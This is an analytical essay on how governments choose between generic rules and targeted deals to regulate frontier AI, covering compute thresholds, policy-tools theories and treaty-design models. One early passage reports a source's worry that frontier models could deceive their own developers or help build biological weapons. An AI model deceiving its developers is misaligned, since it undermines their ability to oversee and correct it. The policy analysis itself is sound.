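# Generic and Targeted Policy Instruments for Regulating Frontier AI

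## What makes a policy instrument generic or targeted

A policy instrument is a means by which a government changes what people or organisations do, such as a law, tax, grant, contract or public warning. A generic instrument applies on the same terms to anyone who meets a stated test, including anyone who meets it later. A targeted instrument is directed at particular companies, models or countries that the government picks out. Governments have begun to use both on the most capable AI systems. They may prefer generic instruments, since writing one rule looks like less work than negotiating many deals, but this is less certain in an industry with only a few companies. Testing whether they do requires definitions precise enough that two people would classify the same measure the same way.

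### Frontier AI and training compute

The most capable AI systems are usually called frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as particularly capable general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines frontier models as the subset of these at or near the state of the art. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rival definitions of frontier AI, including the view that the term is hype, and finds no agreed one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines the frontier by capability, without a numerical threshold, and notes that the boundary keeps moving.

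Definitions like these track what people worry about, but a company cannot easily tell from them what its legal duties are. Whether its model is within a year of the best depends on what its rivals have recently released. Laws therefore tend to use a proxy that a company can measure itself. The best known is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ of these a second would need about three centuries to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. People often confuse FLOP, which is a total, with FLOPS, the number of operations per second.

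A compute threshold attaches legal duties to models, or to their developers, above a stated amount of training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, and faces extra obligations. According to the California report, any useful threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

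Governments want to regulate these few models mainly because of what the models can do. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, formally warned that frontier models can find software vulnerabilities, write working attacks and carry out whole cyberattacks on their own, according to Maples Group's *Ireland Update* (2026). The Board also said that crafting an attack now takes minutes or hours, where human experts took days or weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that models could deceive their own developers or help someone build a biological weapon. They also stress how uncertain and disputed all of this is, and think the chief task of regulation, for now, is to find out more. By their count, five to ten American firms build such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions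 or billions of dollars. Regulating so few firms allows options that are unavailable to regulators overseeing many companies, such as food inspectors.

### Hood's four resources and his scale

*Tools of Government* (Hood, 1983) groups policy instruments by the resource that a government draws on. *Christopher Hood*, a British Academy memoir by Page and McLean (2025), lists the four resources under Hood's mnemonic, NATO: nodality, authority, treasure and organisation. Nodality means being at the centre of information networks, so that a government hears things and others listen to it. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a summary by the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), defines authority as the official power to command or prohibit, treasure as the possession of money or things exchangeable for it, and organisation as a stock of people, skills, buildings and technology.

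Governments can use each resource as an "effector", to change the world, or as a "detector", to learn about it. Detectors matter a good deal for AI because much of what governments want is information. A legal duty to report incidents uses authority as a detector, and a team of government testers uses organisation as one.

Hood also placed tools on a scale by how widely the government aims them, from one party to a group to everyone. Information is the simplest example, since officials can write to a single recipient, send a group-targeted message, or broadcast. The Systemic Risk Board's warning was a broadcast that anyone could read. The European Central Bank's supervisors then sent a group-targeted letter in July 2026 to the chief executives of all "significant institutions" (the larger banks, which they supervise directly), requiring an action plan by the end of October. A private note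 to one AI company about a flaw in one model would be aimed at a single party.

The other resources can also be aimed broadly or narrowly. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing computer-crime law against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which is authority aimed at the world at large. The same order asks officials to look for grant money for applicants who develop AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, which is treasure aimed at a group. Organisation is at its narrowest in an Australian parliamentary committee's proposal, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), for evaluators who would work inside a particular laboratory with "employee-like access". The kind of resource therefore does not determine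 how broadly an instrument is aimed, since legal authority can also bind a single company and money can go to anyone who applies.

Hood's scheme is one of several. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* tabulates six, including one by Doern and Phidd that ranks instruments by how coercive they are. Hood and Margetts revised Hood's scheme in *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (2007). Page and McLean recall that Hood asked whether collecting tools was any more useful than collecting stamps, and answered that the scheme probably had limited practical use beyond making sense of complexity. The scheme classifies instruments but does not explain why a government picks one, which is the subject of theories of instrument choice.

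### Who the measure covers, and who sets the terms

Hood's scale is hard to apply when an industry is small. A law covering every developer who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP applies to anyone by its wording, but in practice it may reach ten companies. One careful reader will classify it under "everyone" and another under "group". Separating two questions that people often conflate resolves this ambiguity.

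Whether a policy instrument is generic or targeted depends on whom it covers and how the government sets its terms. It may cover an open class, which others can enter later, or a closed list. The terms may be uniform or negotiated with each party.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, is open and uniform. According to the National Law Review's guide, *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither criterion refers to a company by name. A bilateral agreement, by contrast, is targeted and has negotiated terms. For example, a laboratory may give one government early access to its models on conditions that the two worked out between them. A government can also make a bilateral agreement with another state.

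The two questions are most useful in mixed cases. An order that puts the same duties on four named companies is targeted because its list is closed, even though its terms are uniform and nobody negotiated them. A law that requires every developer above a threshold to agree an individual testing plan with the regulator has an open class but negotiated terms. It is generic only in its coverage, since the definition also requires the same terms for all, and it may take about as much of the regulator's resources as a set of bilateral deals.

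A policy instrument can set uniform terms and still let companies comply in different ways. The RAISE Act requires every large developer to write a safety framework that addresses the same list of subjects, but each developer writes its own, so the frameworks will differ. The terms would stop being uniform if New York negotiated with each company over which subjects it could leave out.

### Narrow, voluntary and company-based measures

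Three other contrasts get mixed up with this one, partly because the word "targeted" is in general use for all of them.

Generic and targeted measures can each cover broad or narrow subject matter. A rule that deals only with biological weapons can bind every developer in a country, and a deal with one company can cover everything it does. A generic measure can also look targeted because it reaches few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the burden of compute-based regulation "targeted" because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it describes how many companies meet the test this year, and the test would apply to any other company that met it.

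Whether an instrument is legally binding is also separate from whether it is generic or targeted. A government can publish a voluntary code for anyone who wants to follow it, and it can issue a binding order to a single firm. *United States*, Tam's summary of American law for developers and their customers, describes a federal government that has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards while states such as California and New York pass binding ones. Voluntary measures in the American case may tend to be targeted and binding ones generic, but building that correlation into the definitions would hide something that needs explaining.

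The last contrast concerns the trigger, the feature that determines when a law's duties apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish triggers based on the model, its use, or the company behind it. Their example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. (They describe this figure as operations "per second", but it is a total number of operations.) They prefer an entity-based trigger, such as a certain yearly spend on AI research or computing power. Regulating companies rather than models does not by itself make an instrument targeted, because a law with a spending trigger covers every company that spends that much, including those that first do so in later years. Conversely, an official who designates one particular model as dangerous is using a targeted instrument with a model-based trigger.

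### The new-entrant test

Suppose that a company nobody has heard of trains a frontier model next year. For almost any measure, one can tell whether it is generic or targeted by asking whether it would cover that company without a new government decision.

Officials also make decisions under generic rules, so "decision" here means one that could lawfully have gone the other way on the same facts, such as whether to add a company to the list, make it an offer, or designate its model. An inspector who works out that a company earned $510 million last year has no such choice. The test settles only coverage, so one still has to check separately that the terms are uniform. It gives the following results in four awkward cases.

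| Measure | Who it covers | Terms | New entrant covered without a new decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule that only one company meets | Open class | Uniform | Yes, if a rival could come to meet it | Generic |
| List based on published criteria | Depends on whether officials must list everyone who qualifies | Usually uniform | Only if listing is automatic | Generic if automatic, otherwise targeted |
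| Secret threshold | Open in principle | Possibly uniform, but outsiders cannot check | No, where officials must first assess the model | Targeted in operation |
| Identical agreements offered to six companies | Closed list | Uniform | No, unless others may sign as of right | Targeted |

A rule that currently applies to only one company can still be generic, because the test doesn't depend on how many companies the rule covers. If a compute threshold is so high that only one developer has crossed it, the rule will still apply to a second developer as soon as it crosses. The exception is a rule whose criteria no other company could ever meet, which in effect names the company.

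Such a disguise often relies on a date, and the new-entrant test is stricter about this than some courts have been. EU law distinguishes acts that have an addressee from general ones, and *Plaumann Withering* (Winter, 2023) sets out this distinction in connection with who may sue to annul them. In one EU judgment in the Lexploria database, only producers who had already sown their seed and lodged an application could qualify for certain farm payments. These producers formed a "closed class", but the judges still held that the regulation was of general application because it rested on general data and ignored individual circumstances. Under the new-entrant test it would be targeted, because no other producer could join the class. Similarly, a law for every company that trained a model above some size before a past date would be worded as a rule but apply to a fixed list of companies, so it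 would be poor evidence that a government prefers rules.

When the criteria are published, whether an instrument is generic or targeted depends on how much discretion officials have over which companies it covers. New York will hold a register of large frontier developers, but the register only records who meets the criteria, and a developer that fails to register still has the duties. If a minister may choose which of the qualifying companies to list, the criteria narrow the choice without removing it, and a new entrant stays outside until the minister acts. Vague criteria can have the same effect. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would impose safety duties on frontier AI companies. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the government defines these as developers of the most technologically advanced models.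 That class is open to new companies, but unless the legislation defines "most advanced" in measurable terms, somebody will have to decide company by company who belongs to it.

The secret threshold is the hardest of the four to classify. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and has the director of the National Security Agency determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. The framework is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. It does not require anyone to publish the threshold, and in late July *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed what qualifies as a frontier model among the open questions. Secrecy may be justified, since a published cyber benchmark could help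 an attacker. The agency may well apply the same threshold to every developer, in which case an insider could correctly call the measure generic. But a generic instrument needs a stated test, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agency treats developers alike.

Identical agreements with six companies leave out a seventh until someone makes it an offer, even though their shared text makes them look like a rule. The nearest real example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Whether such a document is generic depends on what it says about later signatories. If any company that meets a stated condition may sign on the same terms, the government has made a generic offer, though a voluntary one. Similarly, a treaty that any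 state may join on fixed terms is generic, unlike a memorandum between two governments.

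## What policy-tools theory predicts

Policy-tools theory, a branch of political science, tries to explain why governments choose one instrument over another. None of its main works states a general preference for generic instruments. Several identify something officials care about, such as cost or precision, from which one can infer the kind of instrument officials ought to favour for frontier AI. These predictions conflict, and some favour targeted measures when an industry has only a few companies.

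### Economy with bureaucracy

*Using Bureaucracy Sparingly* (Hood, 1983) offers the closest thing to a case for generic instruments. It says that good administration has traditionally meant getting the result with the "lightest possible administrative tackle". This advice holds however much or little a government wants to intervene. It seems to favour generic instruments, because officials who write one rule don't have to negotiate with each company separately, although how much work this saves depends on the number of companies.

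Hood claims less than this. He treats economy as one canon among several, accepts that it can conflict with justice or speed, and thinks administrators may often have good reasons to put those first. He also identifies three common meanings of "using bureaucracy sparingly" and warns that they are not wholly compatible.

Hood sees Adam Smith's canon of economy in taxation as the ancestor of the advice. Smith objected to taxes that need many officers to collect them, and also to the trouble and vexation that the officers' visits cause taxpayers. A measure can be economical in one of these senses but not the other. If a law makes every developer above a threshold write a safety framework, the regulator spends little on each company, but a developer whose model poses no unusual danger has to write one too. A targeted order would spare that developer, but officials would have to spend more time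 deciding who should receive an order.

Hood's *The Tools of Government* contains the same tension. According to Linder and Peters's (1989) summary in *Instruments of Government*, Hood found that instruments officials can control easily and aim accurately tend to intrude less on the public but use more of the government's resources. Economy therefore favours generic instruments only if it means saving government effort.

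For frontier AI, this predicts different choices by different governments. A regulator with few staff would write a general rule and leave the paperwork to the companies. A government that worries mainly about burdening a young industry would spend more staff time picking out the developers that need attention. In either case, a general rule probably saves only a modest amount of staff time, since so few firms build such systems. Hood also discusses only the point where government meets the public, not the internal work of government offices, so his analysis mostly excludes the work of drafting a rule.

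### Precision and what it costs

Linder and Peters treat economy as one of several things officials weigh. They draw this from earlier work, beginning with Dahl and Lindblom, who concluded in 1953 that less coercive instruments are harder to control and use more resources. Ripley added in 1966 that less selective instruments are cheap to administer but are more intrusive and lose more political support. In 1983 Diver linked accuracy to complexity, arguing that a simple rule is cheap to monitor and enforce but covers some people it shouldn't and misses some it should.

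From this literature Linder and Peters extract three relationships. The more precise an instrument is, the less it intrudes. The less it intrudes, the less public opposition it provokes. But more precision also makes an instrument more complex and more expensive to run. No instrument is best on every count, so the choice depends on how much the person choosing values each. They sort the attributes into four groups:

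- resource-intensiveness, which includes administrative cost and operational simplicity;
- targeting, which includes precision and selectivity;
- political risk, which includes public visibility and the support or opposition an instrument attracts;
- constraint, which includes coerciveness and ideological limits on what government may do.

It would be easy to read "targeting" here as a preference for targeted instruments, but precision is a different property. An instrument is precise if it reaches the right subjects, whether by a list or by a rule. A compute threshold that catches only the developers that worry the government is both generic and precise. An order addressed to the wrong four companies is targeted and imprecise. (The word "generic" also has another meaning in this literature. When Linder and Peters look for a basic set of "generic instruments", they mean basic types such as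 taxes and loans.)

In an industry with thousands of firms, officials usually need case-by-case decisions or complicated criteria to regulate precisely. In frontier AI, a single threshold on the size of training runs might achieve much of that precision with little effort, because so few companies can afford the largest runs. This weakens the usual complaint that general rules burden people who pose no risk. But case-by-case decisions also take little effort when there are only a few cases, so the prediction depends on how closely the threshold tracks danger. If a model trained below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, the rule has produced the kind of error that Diver described, and officials must either complicate the rule or start judging models individually.

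Howlett (2005), in *What Is a Policy Instrument?*, cites Bridget Hutter's observation that policy makers designing European Union programmes appear to have cared more about precise and accurate targeting than about cost or administrative simplicity. If the same is true for AI, a preference in Brussels for generic instruments could not rest mainly on their being cheap to run. However, Howlett gives the finding a single sentence and does not report how many programmes or officials it is based on. Because the finding concerns precision, it does not conflict with the AI Act's compute threshold, provided that EU officials think the threshold picks out the right models.

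Linder and Peters raise a more basic difficulty with comparing broad and narrow instruments. In their example, a central bank that buys and sells bonds acts on the whole economy, while a government that guarantees loans helps only eligible households and firms. Both are likely to affect interest rates, but people seldom see them as competitors or substitutes. The same could be true of AI. A legislature drafting a compute threshold and a security agency negotiating early access to a model may be doing different jobs, and neither need have considered the other's instrument. The claim that governments prefer generic instruments assumes that someone is choosing between generic and targeted ones.

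### State capacity and the number of actors

Howlett and Ramesh's model, from their 1995 textbook *Studying Public Policy*, is the one that deals most directly with small industries. It uses two variables. State capacity is a government's organisational ability to affect the people and organisations it wants to influence. Complexity refers to the "policy subsystem", the network of actors that a government has to deal with on an issue, and it rises with the number and variety of those actors. Howlett reproduces the model in this form:

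| State capacity | High complexity (many actors) | Low complexity (few actors) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Market or subsidy instruments | Direct provision |
| Low | Regulatory or information instruments | Voluntary, community-based or family-based instruments |

According to Howlett, most competitive markets in modern states belong in the top left because the governments of these states face many firms and can steer them with money. Direct provision, where the state does the job itself, suits a capable state facing few actors with few important relationships among them. Voluntary instruments were historically common in health and social policy, where weak states could leave the work to families and charities.

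Frontier developers are few, which puts them in the right-hand column. Generic rules usually take the form of regulation, which appears only in the left-hand column. A government that follows this model would therefore not regulate frontier developers. If it had high capacity, it would do the work itself, for instance by testing models with its own staff or, at the extreme, by building frontier models in a public laboratory. If it had low capacity, it would rely on what the companies do voluntarily.

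Which column applies depends on what the government is trying to do. If it wants safer training runs, it needs to influence a few developers and perhaps their suppliers of chips and data centres. If it wants to stop people misusing a model that anyone can download, it faces a vast number of users, and the left-hand column applies. The AI industry can therefore be simple for one policy and complex for another, even when both concern the same model.

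Capacity differs even more between governments. The United States has legal authority over the American developers and can call on technical bodies such as the National Security Agency. For frontier training, it is at the top right, in the cell for direct provision. A smaller country with no frontier developer has no headquarters to inspect and may have few officials who could evaluate an AI model. It is at the bottom right, where the model predicts voluntary instruments. A later section examines whether governments' voluntary agreements with developers fit this prediction.

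The European Union is harder to place. It has considerable power even over developers based elsewhere, because it can deny them access to a large market, but this legal power does not imply technical skill. New York poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because its RAISE Act puts binding duties on a small number of developers, which neither cell in the right-hand column allows for. A defender of the model could reply that New York faces a more complex network than the number of developers suggests, or that the relevant capacity is the power to legislate, which the model never captured. Both replies are reasonable, but the model is hard to refute if it permits such replies after the fact.

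The table lists kinds of instrument and, as with Hood's resources, a measure of any given kind can be generic or targeted, so a further step is needed to get from the table to the hypothesis about generic instruments. For example, a government that does its own testing can test every model above a threshold or only those it selects. Voluntary measures for a few companies are probably targeted more often than not, since officials can telephone each company, but this is an inference and not part of Howlett and Ramesh's model.

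### Implementation styles

Howlett describes "implementation styles", the combinations of instruments that a government habitually uses in a sector. Each style pairs a substantive instrument, which changes the goods and services available in society, with a procedural one, which changes how policy is made. His example is "adversarial legalism", Robert Kagan's name for the American habit of combining regulation with easy access to the courts.

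The accompanying model is much like the earlier one, but it replaces capacity with the severity of the constraints on the state's resources and legitimacy, and complexity with the size of the policy target.

| Constraints on the state | Large target | Small target |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Institutionalised voluntarism: exhorting companies and building lasting policy networks | Regulatory corporatism: regulating companies and funding the groups that represent interests |
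| Light | Directed subsidisation: financial support, with official recognition for chosen actors | Public provision with oversight: the state does the work and manages the flow of information |

Both models predict that strong states subsidise when they face many actors and provide directly when they face few. Their predictions for weak states differ. When a weak state faces few actors, the earlier model predicts voluntary instruments and the later one predicts regulation. When it faces many, the earlier model predicts regulation or information and the later one predicts exhortation. Howlett credits both models to the same textbook and does not comment on the difference. Elsewhere in the chapter, he writes that a government needs high administrative capacity to use its authority on large numbers of unwilling targets. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier model, in which weak states regulate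 complex networks.

The change of variables may account for some of this. A government can have plenty of staff and little legitimacy, which makes it both capable and constrained. But the tables also disagree about governments with no frontier developer and few technical staff. The earlier table predicts that these governments would ask companies for voluntary commitments, and the later table predicts that they would pass a law. New York's statute fits the later table better. Citing "the Howlett and Ramesh model" to support a prediction about such governments is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified.

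Howlett expects styles to change rarely, because the conditions behind them change slowly. He thinks North American governments moved from directed subsidisation in the nineteenth century to regulatory corporatism in the 1920s and 1930s. More recently, many governments turned to voluntarism or subsidies as the networks they dealt with grew and powerful international actors reduced their independence. His account predicts that each government will treat frontier AI developers roughly as it has treated other industries, regardless of how many companies there are. If so, a generic AI law in a country that usually legislates would be poor evidence that officials had compared the options and preferred a rule.

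Linder and Peters also give reasons to expect that habit influences which instruments governments choose. They suppose that countries with a strong tradition of state intervention, such as Germany and the Scandinavian countries, accept intrusive instruments more readily. Lawyers in government think first of legal instruments, while economists think first of taxes and spending. An agency founded during a period of public expansion may keep favouring expenditure long afterwards. On this view, two agencies in the same country could reach different conclusions about the same developer because one employs mostly lawyers and the other mostly engineers used to working directly with companies.

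They also suggest that an organisation with several groups of clients may rely on regulation to treat them all evenhandedly. This is the closest they come to arguing for generic instruments. A regulator that deals with rival developers would avoid accusations of favouritism if it gave them all the same terms. This concern for fairness would apply even with three companies, when a rule saves hardly any work.

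Howlett classes treaties and political agreements as procedural instruments that work by officially recognising particular actors. He expects governments to use recognition when people distrust the political system as a whole but have no special complaint about the sector. When people distrust only the sector, he expects governments to fund interest groups, and when they distrust both, to reorganise institutions. If the public distrusts AI policy in particular, his framework therefore suggests that governments will create new public bodies or fund outside critics rather than sign agreements with developers. This surprising result probably reflects the framework's focus on who takes part in making policy. A government may sign an agreement with a developer simply to examine its AI model.

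### Coercion and the reputation of the target

Another group of theories starts from the idea that liberal governments need a reason to coerce anyone. Reviewing the field in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* (1990), Schneider and Ingram credit Doern and Wilson with proposing that all instruments lie on a scale of coercion and that policies move along it over time, from less coercive to more. Linder and Peters describe the rule decision-makers would be following, which is to choose the least coercive instrument not yet tried, other things being equal.

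For frontier AI, this predicts voluntary commitments first and binding duties later. It doesn't directly predict coverage, which is separate from whether a measure is binding. Linder and Peters also report a challenge from Trebilcock and colleagues, who found that electoral self-interest explains politicians' choices better than a dislike of coercion does. A politician seeking credit would want a visible measure, which could as easily be a new law as a public deal with a famous company.

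Lowi (1972), in *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice*, sorts policy into four types by whether coercion is remote or immediate and whether it applies to individual conduct or to the environment in which people act.

| Likelihood of coercion | Applied to individual conduct | Applied to the environment of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Distributive, such as a subsidy | Constituent, such as setting up an agency |
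| Immediate | Regulative, such as a ban on fraudulent advertising | Redistributive, such as a progressive income tax |

The distinction between conduct and environment is similar to, but not the same as, the one between targeted and generic instruments. The RAISE Act is generic, but it applies to individual conduct because it penalises a developer only after that developer breaches a duty. An order to a single company also applies to individual conduct, so Lowi would class both as regulative. A general tax on computing power would be closer to coercion through the environment, because it would make large training runs more expensive for everyone without requiring an official to judge anyone's behaviour.

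Lowi argued that each type of policy creates its own politics. Governments can hand out distributive benefits in small pieces, so the losers are hard to identify and conflict stays low. A regulative policy produces an open fight between those who gain and those who lose. For frontier AI, this implies that a contract or a grant of computing time for one developer should be politically easier than a duty on all developers. If governments make many such contracts and grants, low conflict would explain it, even if they had no preference between targeting one developer and covering all of them.

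*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) contrasts Lowi's scheme with a rival one from James Q. Wilson, which classifies a policy change by whether it concentrates or disperses costs and benefits. A safety duty on frontier developers concentrates its costs on a few firms and disperses its benefits across the public. Those firms have good reason to organise against the duty, while each citizen gains too little to organise for it. This reverses the expectation in Linder and Peters that a more precise instrument provokes less opposition. That expectation might well hold in an industry of small firms, since a narrow measure leaves most people alone. But frontier developers have the money to fight a measure that affects only them, and making the rule more precise does not reduce their incentive to do so.

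Schneider and Ingram add another factor, the reputation of the people a policy targets. Department of Justice Canada attributes five types of tool to them: authority, incentives, capacity, symbolic and hortatory tools, and learning. Learning tools suit problems that officials do not yet understand, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see frontier AI as such a problem. Either a reporting duty on all developers or a testing agreement with a single developer would help officials learn about it.

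In a later article, *Social Construction of Target Populations* (1993), Schneider and Ingram argued that a group's political power and public image together shape how policy treats it. Powerful groups with a good image receive benefits and light burdens. Powerful groups with a bad image receive hidden benefits and burdens that sound severe but do little. Weak groups with a good image get sympathy but inadequate help, and weak groups with a bad image get punished.

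Frontier developers are powerful in their home countries, but opinions of them differ. Officials who see them as national champions would offer them money and let them regulate themselves. If the public comes to see them as reckless, the theory predicts highly visible measures that impose weak obligations. A foreign developer may have little influence with the government and a worse reputation, which makes a ban that names it more likely. A government could therefore apply a mild general rule to domestic developers and a harsh targeted measure to a foreign one. The small number of developers probably strengthens this effect, because voters can recognise and judge each one.

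### How well researchers have tested the theories

The empirical support for these predictions is thin. Linder and Peters call their proposed relationships tentative and offer them as hypotheses. Howlett likewise describes the Howlett and Ramesh table as a set of hypotheses, illustrates it with broad historical examples, and asks scholars to do more empirical work to test their models. Lowi never developed his categories into a connected set of testable predictions. In *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'*, a scholar who had spent a fair amount of time classifying policies admits to never having decided where the lines between the categories fall, partly because a single agency often administered several types of policy at once.

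Case studies have not settled which instruments suit which problems. Linder and Peters complain that the investigator has to classify both the problem and the instrument, then judge whether they matched, so the results depend heavily on the investigator. In research on how governments carry out policy, the method had produced contradictory propositions.

They proposed asking the officials instead. The officials would compare 23 representative instruments, from cash grants to prohibitions, or rate them on eight criteria, including cost, visibility, intrusiveness and precision of targeting. Such a survey could show whether officials value precision above economy, as Hutter's observation suggests. It would need some changes to settle the question of generic and targeted instruments, because the list includes "license/permit" and "fine" without specifying whether they apply to an open class or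 to a named company.

Officials may also be unable to explain their choice of instruments. Linder and Peters cite Steven Kelman's 1981 study of environmental policy, in which few decision-makers could justify their preferences in any detail. They relied on vague ideological leanings and on whatever instruments were already in use. If the officials who write AI policy are similar, a count of generic and targeted measures would mostly reflect each government's habits. Better evidence would come from a case in which the same officials considered both a general rule and a set of individual deals, and recorded the reasons for their choice.

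## The cost of one rule against the cost of many agreements

The economic case for one general rule over a set of individual deals starts with Hood's canon of economy, which suggests a saving because officials write the rule once but must negotiate each agreement separately. A rule also requires less knowledge of each company, since its drafters need to know only roughly what developers can do, while a negotiator must know what a particular developer can do and how much that would cost it. The rule also automatically covers developers that enter the market later.

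These premises are only partly true. Enforcement costs grow with the number of companies even if drafting costs do not, and officials who know little about each company will write a rule that fits some of them badly. According to *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards*, critics of uniform environmental, health and safety standards complain that every firm has to comply, however much it costs. In principle, an agency could set penalties so that firms with unusually high compliance costs break the rule and pay the penalty. But the paper argues that enforcement agencies tend to care more about the benefits of compliance than about its costs, so they would enforce the rule too strictly unless the legislature limited their budgets. Letting firms pay instead of complying looks even worse for a dangerous AI model, because a fine would not undo a disaster the model caused.

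### Thompson and Verdier's model

Thompson and Verdier (2013), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, built a formal model of the same trade-off for treaties. They define a multilateral agreement as one that puts general obligations on many states, and a bilateral agreement as one that puts obligations only on particular states. In the model, a "founder" (one state or a small group acting together) pays other states to join an agreement to cut back an activity that harms their neighbours, such as polluting or overfishing.

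States differ in how much joining an agreement would cost them. A pure multilateral treaty gives every member the same payment, so the payment has to be large enough for the most reluctant member, and the others get more than they needed. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus". Bilateral deals avoid it because the founder can pay each state just enough to join, but the founder then has transaction costs for every deal. These include drafting, negotiating and safeguarding the agreement, and later renegotiating it, monitoring it and settling disputes.

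Suppose, for illustration, that five states would need payments of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 to join, and that each agreement of either kind costs 3 to process.

| Approach | Payments | Transaction costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all five | 5 × 9 = 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Five bilateral deals | 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 9 = 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A treaty for the three cheapest, and deals with the other two | (3 × 3) + 5 + 9 = 23 | 9 | 32 |

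The mixture is cheapest because the payments rise slowly at first and then steeply. The surplus is small among the first three states, so saving on negotiations matters more, but including the last two would make a common payment very expensive. The founder can also leave a state out. If each member's cooperation is worth 10 to the founder, the fifth state is not worth including, since it would cost 9 in payment plus 3 to process the agreement. If processing an agreement cost 6 instead of 3, the founder would also drop the fourth state and keep only the three-member treaty.

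The formal version derives the payments from the members' behaviour. There are N members. A member that does an amount x of the harmful activity gains b√x and pays cx, and each unit does harm e to every other member. Left alone, it chooses x = (b/2c)², the point where one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. If the member also counted the harm to the other N − 1 members, it would choose the smaller amount (b/2(c + e(N − 1)))². The founder gets it there by paying e(N − 1) for each unit given up, which equals the harm that the unit would have done. Multiplying that rate by the size of the cut gives the payment for each member:

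payment = e(N − 1) × (b²/4) × [1/c² − 1/(c + e(N − 1))²]

Because b is squared, a member that gains twice as much from the activity costs four times as much to bring in. Thompson and Verdier let b rise in equal steps from one member to the next, so the curve is flat at first and then steep. The payment is zero if the activity does no harm to others, however much the members differ.

The founder moves first and makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. It chooses which member is the last to be included in the common treaty and which is the last to be brought in at all. The members then accept or refuse at the same time, without coordinating, and nobody cheats after signing. A regulator could not count on companies responding separately, since they can form a trade association.

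The model predicts that founders will use a multilateral treaty if only transaction costs are high, and bilateral deals if only the member surplus is high. If both are high, founders should combine the two kinds of agreement and leave out the most states. If neither is high, Thompson and Verdier think the outcome depends on factors outside their model. A regulator facing a handful of similar developers could be in this last position. It would have few deals to negotiate and would lose little by treating the companies alike, so neither factor would explain which instrument it chose.

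They compare these predictions with four sets of international agreements.

| Regime | Transaction costs | Member surplus | Prediction | Outcome, according to Thompson and Verdier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment | Low | High | Bilateral, with moderate exclusion | More than 2,700 bilateral treaties; 176 countries have at least one |
| Human rights | High | Low | Multilateral, with moderate exclusion | Multilateral treaties, nearly all with more than 100 ratifications |
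| Climate change | High | High | Combination, with more exclusion | Two core treaties with different duties for different states; only 38 countries took on binding targets |
| Trade | High | High | Combination, with more exclusion | A multilateral core plus bilateral deals; 23 states signed at first, and more than three-quarters of all states eventually joined |

Investment treaties are easy to negotiate because most investor countries start from a model text, and easy to monitor because the investing firm notices at once if the host government breaks the terms. In climate negotiations, states adjusted the terms for individual members within a multilateral treaty. The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries different targets, and the European Union let Japan, Canada and Russia count extra carbon sinks, such as forests, towards their targets. All three then ratified the Protocol.

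The four cases fit the model well, but Thompson and Verdier chose them and rated their transaction costs already knowing the outcomes. They call the cases illustrations. Human rights fits the mechanism poorly, because the model works through payments and one reason they give for the high transaction costs in this case is that states can hardly pay each other to respect rights. In the investment case, they accept that standard texts lowered the transaction costs of later treaties, so those low costs are partly a result of decades of bilateral treaties. They also concede that the prediction about exclusion is only partly right for trade.

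Double taxation is another difficulty. *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism* notes that states address it through about 2,000 bilateral treaties, although the economic rationale is similar to that for trade, which has a multilateral agreement. Some explanations do not depend on cost. De Bièvre and van Ommeren (2021), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Institutional Choice*, trace bilateral trade deals to firms that sell differentiated products and prefer segmented markets. Blum (2008), in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, thinks that officials often choose by instinct, because their political school or part of the bureaucracy identifies with one form. Kelman found something similar among environmental officials. Comparing costs can therefore show which instrument a government ought to find cheaper without explaining why it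 chose the one it did.

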